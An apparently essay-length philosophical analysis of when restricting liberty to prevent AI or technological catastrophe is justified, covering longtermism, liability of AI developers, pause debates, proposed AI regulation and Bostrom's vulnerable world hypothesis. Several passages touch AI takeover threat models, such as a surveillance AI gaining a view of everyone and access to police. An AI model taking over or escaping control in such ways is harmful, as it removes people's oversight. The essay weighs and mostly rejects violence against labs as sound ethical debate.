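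The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* by imagining someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. It would be indecent to refuse to press it because one's own cause is music. If a second button supports the arts, and only the first button pressed will work, some people may think it permissible to choose the arts over one life, but nobody decent would choose them over preventing a genocide. Any freedom people have to favor their own cause therefore shrinks as the stakes rise.

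Chappell adds that good people want to do more than avoid breaking their duties. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible has reason to choose the better option, even if no one could blame her for choosing another.

His examples are convincing when helping requires almost no sacrifice. The underlying idea also has support outside consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, W. D. Ross, who believed in independent duties not to kill, lie or break promises, thought that people must do the most good they can whenever doing so violates none of these duties.

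Unruh's latitude also suits private donors better than governments, because a donor may prefer music but a health minister may not run a hospital according to her tastes. But the minister spends other people's money and can imprison them, so she needs to be more careful about rights than a donor. Neither philosopher gives her a reason to lock up the sister, since Unruh denies the duty that might demand it and Chappell stresses that the principle he defends is compatible with absolutism.

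### The rights of people who don't exist yet

If future people have rights, the conflict is between their rights and ours rather than between a right and a quantity of value. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, argues that future people already have rights, but weaker ones than ours.

Floris uses "expected persons" for future people who are sufficiently likely to exist. Suppose a government could prevent terrible climate damage two thousand years from now but instead spends the money on trivial benefits for its citizens. Floris thinks the government wrongs those distant people immediately, even if a later generation prevents the damage. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes we can respect although they no longer exist.

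Floris argues that expected people have weaker rights than existing people because their moral importance depends on what they are likely to become. An opportunity to educate poor children matters only because educating them matters, so the education is worth more than the opportunity. Similarly, being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters. On this view, existing people have a higher moral status at any given time, though expected people will have the same status once they exist.

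On Floris's view, present people's interests take priority over future people's when the two are equally weighty. If the government could either prevent the climate damage or feed hungry citizens, and these mattered equally, it should feed the citizens. But future people's basic interests can outweigh present people's trivial ones, just as those who rank humans above animals can still think it worse to cause an animal severe pain than a person slight discomfort. Floris concludes that his view allows the future to be a key moral priority, but not the most important one.

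That conclusion is too quick if the number of claims matters. If each future person's claim had only a hundredth of the weight of a living person's, the claims of 10¹⁴ future people would still weigh as much as those of a trillion living people, over a hundred times the present population. Floris would also need something like Curran's limit on adding claims to keep future people's claims from outweighing those of everyone alive.

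Floris's view, like person-affecting views, faces a further difficulty with extinction. His examples are mostly about the conditions in which future people will live, and a right to decent conditions does not obviously include a right to be born. So his view supports the sister's claim over that of any one future person, but it may give future people no complaint against a painless extinction.

### Why longtermists advise against violating rights

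Greaves and MacAskill consider whether their argument could justify atrocities. Even if the French Revolution eventually made the world more liberal and democratic, they deny that this would justify the guillotine, for two reasons. First, a near-absolute prohibition becomes much more plausible when the violations are that serious. Second, there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

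Longtermists also appeal to moral uncertainty as a reason to respect rights. An official who is fairly confident that only consequences matter might be wrong, and if rights matter in themselves, violating them would do something terrible to an innocent person. But the same reasoning can favor violating rights. If she multiplies her confidence in each theory by what is at stake under it, even 1% confidence in counting every future life may be enough to justify the violation. With 10¹⁴ people to come, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth 100 million lives on average, and 1% of that is still a million. Moral uncertainty therefore protects the innocent person only if there is some limit on how much the larger number can outweigh other considerations.

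The argument from error is more practical. *Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics* points out that direct calculation works well for a paramedic choosing between a few casualties whose chances of survival are known. It works much less well when there are many possible actions and little information, as is usual for anyone trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe. Locking up the sister might make the thief sell the files instead of returning them. If locking her up has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 1,600.

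People who act on such estimates are also likely to be the ones who got them wrong. Suppose a hundred officials consider similar detentions, none of which would help. A few will overestimate the benefit by chance, and those few will make the arrests.

The third reason is trust. Preventing an AI catastrophe depends on companies reporting accidents, rival governments accepting inspections and the public obeying new laws. People won't cooperate with those who imprison their relatives whenever the expected benefits outweigh the harms, and the loss of trust would last longer than the emergency.

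Critics reply that this makes the sister's protection depend on the facts. Even after allowing for error, 1,600 expected lives is a large number, and a consequentialist might still detain her. If the police could do it secretly, the damage to trust might disappear, and better forecasting could remove much of the uncertainty. She would keep her liberty only while the calculation favoured it, whereas a right is supposed to protect her even when it doesn't.

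The critics are right about error and trust, and about Greaves and MacAskill's point that alternatives are almost always available. They are less fair to near-absolutism, which gives rights weight of their own. But near-absolutism still lets rights be overridden when the stakes are high enough, and anyone arguing for an override would cite the enormous numbers in the case for strong longtermism. A longtermist who wants to rule this out has to explain why 10¹⁴ expected lives don't pass the threshold. The most promising explanations limit how far weak claims can add up and how much tiny probabilities count, but both limits also weaken the case for strong longtermism.

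### Tests for a justified restriction

These arguments suggest six tests for any policy that restricts people's freedom in order to prevent a catastrophe. An absolutist will refuse to apply them to the gravest violations of rights, and a consequentialist will treat them as rules for avoiding mistakes.

1. Effectiveness: there must be evidence that the restriction will reduce the risk by enough to matter. A guess at a one-in-a-million benefit isn't evidence.
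2. Necessity: no less harmful measure would achieve nearly as much. This follows from Greaves and MacAskill's point about the guillotine.
3. Proportionality: the benefit must be large enough for the harm done, and the people who gain must have claims that are serious beside those of the people who lose. Curran's test helps here, because it asks whether each beneficiary could decently refuse to take the risk themselves.
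4. Fair distribution: the burden must not fall on a few people merely because they are easy to reach. Nobody experiences the sum of all the benefits, so a large total doesn't compensate the person who pays for it. Where the burden can't be shared, the others owe compensation.
5. Time limits: the restriction must end on a fixed date unless someone makes the case for it again. Estimates of the danger can change greatly within a year, and emergency powers that never expired could help to create the permanent dictatorship that they were meant to prevent.
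6. Review: someone independent of those who imposed the restriction must be able to examine the evidence and end it. Officials who overestimated the benefit are badly placed to discover their own mistake.

The more a policy takes from people, the more demanding each test becomes. Even detaining innocent people can pass, as quarantine shows. Suppose a traveller has a 10% chance of carrying a deadly virus. Keeping her at home for two weeks protects the people around her from a substantial risk, and the same rule applies to anyone with the same exposure. The state can replace her wages and release her early if she tests negative for the virus.

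Locking up the thief's sister fails on nearly every count. The benefit is tiny and rests on a guess about how her brother will react. The police could search for him instead. She would bear the whole burden because of whose sister she is, and a court reviewing her detention could find nothing she could do to end it. Much weaker evidence could justify requiring companies to report dangerous failures in their AI systems, because that imposes far less on anyone than a year in prison does.

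## Imposing the risk, and stopping those who impose it

The thief who copied the AI's files has a much weaker complaint than his sister. The police harm him if they break down his door and hold him until they have every copy, but he created the danger and could end it by handing the files back. Companies that build advanced AI haven't stolen anything, but some critics think they have put themselves in a similar position. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* is a popular version of this argument.

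A more careful version of the argument starts from rights. People who build AI that may kill everyone expose eight billion others to a risk of death without their consent. A government that stops the builders is defending the public rather than sacrificing an innocent person for a greater good. This is the strongest case for restriction because it needs no estimate of how many people will live in the far future, and it overrides no one's rights, since the right to liberty never included a right to endanger other people.

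### When imposing a risk wrongs people

Everyone endangers other people a little. If people needed permission from everyone they exposed to any risk of death, nobody could drive a car or fly a plane over a town. Driving seems acceptable because each driver adds very little risk and most of the people at risk also benefit from cars. The law also sets speed limits and makes drivers carry insurance.

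Each person who helps build the most advanced AI may impose far more risk on others than a driver does. Cars kill over a million people a year, but more than a billion people drive, so an average driver's share is roughly one death every thousand years. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, and 10,000 people share the responsibility equally, each one's share is 8,000 expected deaths. Insurance couldn't compensate the victims, because extinction would leave nobody to receive a payment.

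The risk is also imposed without consent. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained that "the public never agreed to the risks", according to rcc's comment on the institute's new advertising campaign (*rcc's Shortform*, 2026).

AI companies reply that the public will share the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone dying of cancer might sensibly accept a 1% risk of extinction for a cure, but a healthy twenty-year-old has much less to gain. Even a surgeon with excellent odds has to ask before operating. Nobody could ask eight billion people individually, so the nearest substitute for consent is a public decision that binds the companies, without which a developer is choosing the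 risk for everyone else.

The argument also depends on the danger being real. If Pinker is right that most doom scenarios are preposterous, the developers threaten almost nobody, and stopping them takes away their freedom for little benefit. But defence doesn't require certainty. The police stop drunk drivers even though nearly all would have got home safely. The sceptical forecasters' figure of 0.12% is about a 1-in-800 chance of catastrophe. Nobody has to accept a risk like that so that a company can skip a safety test, though it would be a much weaker reason to close the company down.

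### Who is liable

In the ethics of defence, people are liable if, because of how they have acted, it wouldn't wrong them to use necessary and proportionate force or restriction against them to avert a threat. This differs from guilt and from legal liability, which usually means having to pay damages. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but he chose to drive and knew that cars can kill. McMahan thinks that if one of the two must be harmed, it should be the driver. Other philosophers think that liability requires some fault.

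Liability is always to a particular harm. If a push would stop an attacker, the attacker isn't liable to be shot.

The clearest case is the head of a leading AI company, who decides whether to train the next model and knows that it may be dangerous. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports Amodei's warning that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If such a leader sincerely believes that his company makes everyone safer, he is less blameworthy, but he still needs permission to impose the risk, just as a surgeon who believes in an untested operation needs permission to perform it. He is liable to compulsory inspections, to an order to stop training, and to losing his job if he defies that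 order.

A junior engineer makes a tiny contribution, and the company could replace her within weeks. She probably knows about the danger, since in July 2026 more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Being replaceable doesn't clear her of responsibility. If ten people push a car off a cliff and nine would have been enough, all ten took part. But because she is replaceable, harming her would achieve almost nothing, and a harm that averts no threat can't be defence. She is liable to little more than the rules that bind everyone in her job, including a ban that ends the job.

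A chip maker's product can be used to forecast the weather or to train a dangerous model, so the company's liability depends on what it knows about the buyer. If it sells 100,000 chips to a company that has just refused a safety test, it resembles a gun dealer who sells to a customer after hearing of his plans to harm someone, and it becomes liable to limits on its sales.

An ordinary user pays $20 a month for help with recipes and tax forms. If the company's revenue is $24 billion a year, she supplies a hundred-millionth of it, and she has little reason to think she is endangering anyone. She isn't liable to any harm, but a ban would take away a service she uses and might delay a treatment she needs. Defenders of a ban can discount the developer's lost profits, because he is liable to lose them, but they have to count the patient's loss in full. The best objection to a long halt is therefore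 the harm to patients rather than the rights of AI companies.

### If a worse developer would take over

Amodei also defends building AI on the grounds that refusing would leave it to authoritarian powers. In autumn 2026, a related argument divided people who fear AI. In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticised the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". On that view, safety-minded companies must stop building advanced AI and their staff should resign, whatever their rivals do.

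According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander supports Plan A, a worldwide pause, but expects it to fail. Under Plan C, his fallback, the most careful companies stay ahead and pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous. They use their lead to make one system safe, then release it at the last moment before reckless rivals catch up. Alexander argues that if careful people leave now, no careful company will be in front when Plan A fails. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, adds that caution is expensive, so only a company with a lead can afford it.

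Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He accepts that Plan A probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes depend on Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that the world should prepare for both plans, but he doesn't think this settles what one person or company should do. Many actions help both plans, and he says public resignations plainly work. He also says that building such a machine seems wrong by deontological standards, though he isn't a deontologist.

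The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, could get a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more zealously. Williams objected to the view that George obviously ought to accept, because it ignores the difference between what George does and what somebody else does. Plan C is harder to defend than George taking the job, because George could reduce the harm by working slowly, whereas the careful company has to work fast enough to stay ahead. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

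If a company lowered the total risk, it would be hard to name anyone it wronged, because everyone would be safer than if it had refused. But the company itself judges whether it lowers the risk. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that Plan C amounts to the same reasoning as open jingoism, which is that we are the good guys, so we must get there first. Every competitor can reason that way, and if five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong.

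Alexander answered that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender merely because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself too, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them as well.

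Pace's comparison is better in one respect, because a careful AI company endangers the same bystanders as a reckless one, while Ukraine's army mainly threatens the invaders. Nuclear weapons do threaten bystanders, which makes them Alexander's best example, but a country can deter its enemies without ever firing them, whereas Plan C ends with somebody switching on the dangerous AI.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping alone. A company could pause work on new capabilities, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Suppose racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a joint pause would cut that to 4%, and a failed pause would raise it to 11% by shrinking the careful company's lead. If *p* is the chance that rivals join, pausing lowers the risk when

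$$4p + 11(1-p) < 10$$

so it is worth trying if *p* is above one in seven. The figures are invented, but they show that a pause can make sense even when it will probably fail. Irving concedes that such pauses aren't simply easier to get, because the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. They do happen on a small scale. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

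Alexander is right that a company that stops on its own could sometimes make things worse. But a company that uses this as an excuse to continue still owes the public evidence that its presence lowers the risk, counting the risk from rivals it has spurred on. Nor can it use this excuse to oppose a law that stops its rivals too, and Alexander himself wants a mutual pause most of all.

### Would anyone accept extinction for happier machines?

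So far we have assumed that developers want people to survive. But in *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) charges that utilitarians (consequentialists who judge results by total well-being) at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

The reasoning he fears is easy to construct. Suppose a utilitarian values a human future at 100 units and a future of happy machines, without people, at 1,000. She would prefer a 20% chance of the machine future to a certain human future, even if people would die out whether the gamble succeeded or failed.

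She would have good reasons of her own to hesitate. Nobody knows whether AI can feel pleasure, and if it can't, she would have exchanged humanity for a universe without pleasure. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste also implies that she has time to wait and find out. But these reasons hold only while she is unsure. If she became certain that the machines would be happier, her theory would favour the exchange, and only a side constraint against killing would rule it out.

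The charge is about motives, which outsiders can seldom check. Someone who agrees with Greaves that AI might replace people without a loss of value is also easily mistaken for someone willing to kill to bring that about, even if they find the idea monstrous. A leader who regarded everyone's death as an acceptable sacrifice would be much more culpable than one who was trying to prevent it, and there would be a strong case for removing him. But it is more practical to write safety rules that work whatever a company's leaders privately hope for.

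### The limits that developers proposed

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on their own industry. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models.
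3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen this waiting period.
5. An agency can hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block training as well as release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an investor's commentary, calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

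Some people who fear AI think the plan is far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He would pause AI research at once and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if China was determined to race. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait by itself, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

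Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a looser approach. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is at best an indirect guide to whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a bank.

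In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone independent decides when a limit may move. But Parekh notes that OpenAI specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement, and without them the companies that impose the risk would also judge whether it was acceptable.

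### Do the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules. The worry is that large companies will use safety law to shut out competitors. A compliance department costing $50 million a year takes 0.25% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Established companies also have staff who can help an agency decide what counts as safe, and those staff may define it as whatever their company already does.

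Alexander thinks a corporate plot of this kind would be incredibly dumb. The details of Amodei's plan partly support him, because a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask to remain open to lawsuits and to 50 different state laws. A waiting period is also hardest on whichever company has the best new model. Capability thresholds are more worrying, because if the agency stopped all training above a certain level, the companies already at that level could keep selling their models while newcomers waited for permission to catch up.

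A safety rule isn't unjust just because someone profits from it. But a restriction counts as defence only if it reduces the danger, and a rule that merely moved the same dangerous work into fewer companies would not reduce it. To limit how much a rule favours large companies, legislators could exempt small models, publish the tests, and bar evaluators, for some years after an inspection, from taking jobs at the companies they inspected.

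A ban would be harder to turn into a commercial advantage, since companies couldn't sell systems they weren't allowed to build. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would put AI and advanced computing under comprehensive government control. A ban could therefore protect people from one concentration of power while creating another in the government.

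### Where defence stops

Every law is ultimately backed by force. Officials can enter a building, for example, if its owner ignores a court order. In a 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky applied this internationally, arguing that governments should agree to shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed the agreement. He thought countries should fear a violation of the ban more than a war between states.

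MIRI's technical governance team set out a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training, banned dangerous research and checked that members complied, while leaving today's safe AI in use. MIRI's *Summary* gives the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

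Whether an airstrike could ever be proportionate depends heavily on that premise. Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed country had a 2% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people. That is 20 million deaths on average, so the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point to save more lives than it took. Someone who thinks the data centre will probably kill everyone will easily believe that it would. Someone who puts the risk from that data centre at 1% would also have to believe that bombing it removed over a quarter of the danger, even though the owners might rebuild underground.

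The strike must also pass tests other than proportionality. It would kill cleaners and neighbours who aren't liable to attack. International law permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the approval of the UN Security Council, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A country that never joined the treaty hasn't broken a promise. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against a state that has agreed to inspections, breaks the agreement and refuses every peaceful remedy, and weakest against a country outside the treaty whose data centre others merely suspect.

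None of this supports violence by private people. Even if a lab leader is liable to defensive force, that liability extends only to harm that is necessary and would avert the threat. Killing a chief executive would not erase the company's models, and several rivals would carry on. Lawful means also remain available, including elections, lawsuits, resignations and bills already before legislatures.

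Even a sincere attacker has no good way to find out whether he is mistaken. Coxon's warning reached more than 100 million people. If one in ten million of them wrongly concluded that violence was justified, there would be ten attackers, each certain that he was defending humanity. A state can make terrible mistakes too, but it can hold a hearing, demand evidence and reverse an order to stop training, whereas a killing can't be reversed.

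Sabotage that hurts nobody, such as burning an empty server hall, fails for much the same reasons. The company would claim on its insurance, rebuild with tighter security, and be less willing to let inspectors in. Employees who might have spoken publicly about the danger would have to worry about being associated with the arsonists.

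## Surveillance and policing to prevent catastrophe

Surveillance to catch would-be mass murderers falls mostly on people who endanger nobody, because the police don't know in advance whom to watch, whereas an order to stop training a dangerous model restricts people who chose to build it. If almost anyone could destroy a city, the police might have to watch everyone.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument that surveillance and policing could one day be necessary to prevent catastrophe. Critics who treat the paper as a plea for a global police state are not quite right, and neither are defenders who say Bostrom was only analysing a possibility.

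### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but some people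 would have hidden theirs. Sooner or later, extortionists, fanatics and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that nearly everyone condemns.
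- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom describes four ways it could happen:

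| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from destructive acts | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Regulation that binds every state |
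| 0 | A technology that seems safe has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and research, if anyone suspects the danger |

Scientists have made the kind of mistake that Type 0 involves. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. Before the first atomic test, physicists had calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately that calculation was correct.

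AI could fit more than one of Bostrom's types of vulnerability. A model that taught amateurs to start a pandemic would create a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence under Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom considers other remedies before he turns to surveillance. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and so harmful that he would count it as an existential catastrophe. He suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. If one person could use it to kill anywhere between a million and ten billion people, with each power of ten equally likely, the range covers four powers of ten. Halving the number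 of attackers lowers the death toll by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would change the outcome in about 7.5% of cases.

Bostrom then imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a computer system. AI looks for suspicious activity and passes it to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose. He estimates that the system could cover the whole world for $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of the world's annual output.

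Such a system would take years to build, but there might be only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to use it. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the system.

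He is much less hopeful that domestic surveillance could address Type 2a, where states themselves are the danger. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. For this type, he looks to global governance, such as an institution that could order every state to disarm and send inspectors to check.

### What Bostrom endorses

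Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that if it is true, a general ability to prevent such disasters would require far stronger policing and global governance. He concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen both, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, but declines to give an overall judgement. He suggests starting with modest steps, such as background checks for staff in some biology labs and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else.

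Bostrom doesn't recommend freedom tags, his imagined wearable surveillance devices, for the world as it is, but he calls the case for surveillance and global governance considerable, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis. He adds that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return. If a single use of a biological weapon could kill billions, he thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse continuous surveillance, unless it had another, almost perfectly reliable safeguard.

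Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks because, he says, people already know them. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone looking for unnoticed benefits of stronger governance should look for unnoticed harms too. This complaint is fair, because a new reason for surveillance should make someone more sympathetic to it only if there isn't an equally strong new reason against it.

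### How many innocent people a detector would accuse

Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. A detector identifies all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would accuse about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 10,000 for each attacker. The chance that an accused person is an attacker is

$$\frac{800}{800+0.001\times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.01\%$$

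The detector correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people, but attackers are so rare that 99.99% of the people it accuses are innocent. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 attackers. The detector would still accuse up to 1,000 innocent people for each attacker.

Bostrom also predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". To stay within that ratio with 800 attackers, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 100,000. If a second check also had an error rate of 0.1%, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, both would flag only 8,000 innocent people. But the errors would probably overlap. A microbiologist who hated the government and read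 a lot about historical plagues might look suspicious to any detector.

False alarms are a far stronger objection to detaining people than to checking a video. If the system raised 8 million alarms a day and an officer spent ten minutes on each, this would take about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a rich world could afford. An officer would look through the average person's camera about once every three years, which is a serious intrusion but far less serious than prison.

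The detector would also miss some attackers. If it missed 1%, eight of the 800 would get through. That might be a good result if each could destroy one city, but not if any one of them could kill everyone. Weapons that could kill everyone give the strongest reason for total surveillance, but it is least likely to prevent their use because it would have to stop every attacker. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 800, the system could miss no more than about one attacker in 7,600, and making it more sensitive would usually produce more false alarms.

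### Would a watched world be safer?

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that well-meaning people run the surveillance system, that it works extremely well and covers the whole world, and that everyone has agreed to it democratically. Even then, Brewer expects people to become more conventional, because new and unpopular ideas often develop in private. Humanity would also depend heavily on one defence, and people who trusted it might neglect the others.

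Brewer then drops the assumptions one at a time. If the system covers only some countries, attackers can operate from the others. If its managers are corrupt or power-hungry, they can use it to crush peaceful protest. People who want to do enormous harm would also have a good reason to seek jobs within the system.

The loss of eccentricity is a real harm, but a supporter of surveillance could fairly say that it is small compared with 1.2 billion deaths, or 15% of humanity. Who runs the system matters much more, because bad managers could do as much harm as the attackers.

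*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok 2022) argues that faster progress may be safer than tighter control, because dangerous technologies have antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines and better masks could defeat an engineered virus without anyone watching the labs. If people develop many technologies at once, rather than one at a time, the antidote may arrive with the danger instead of too late.

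The benefit of drawing more balls at once may be small. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and its antidote. If people draw the balls singly, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together about 9% of the time, so the black ball still comes first about 45% of the time. Even that small benefit assumes that an antidote works as soon as someone invents it. A vaccine that is still in the laboratory protects almost nobody, while an attacker has to release a virus only once. Tabarrok's point about speed is better, since a world that could make and distribute a vaccine within weeks would be in danger for a shorter time.

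Tabarrok is most convincing about governments. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make a destructive arms race trivial to solve, since the authority could forbid it. Tabarrok replies that a government with the power to solve a problem won't necessarily do so. Many governments, for example, subsidise fossil fuels when they could tax them. A world state would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself, to deter rebels, and it might suppress harmless inventions that could strengthen its opponents.

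The surveillance system would also need powerful AI to watch billions of video feeds. For anyone worried about an AI takeover, this is an especially bad idea, because the freedom tags would give the AI a view of nearly everyone and a direct line to armed police.

Tabarrok accepts that moderate international monitoring can reduce some risks, as it has with nuclear weapons, but he objects to a state strong enough to prevent everything.

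### Mapping the dangers instead

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković adds two remedies to Bostrom's list. The first is a map of possible technologies that shows how each depends on others, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Researchers could then find the black balls before anyone drew them. Ćirković compares this to the work of a mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he knows how the main groups of parts work together.

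The comparison is optimistic, because a mechanic has seen thousands of cars break down and nobody has seen a civilisation do so. A good map would also be an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, because it would show attackers where to look. But a rough map could still be useful. For example, it is easy to foresee that cheaper ways to enrich uranium are more dangerous than better ways to detect a disease.

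Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of attackers by opposing totalitarianism. He thinks that repression creates a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilisation, and he names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, more surveillance could create more attackers, which would lead to calls for even more surveillance.

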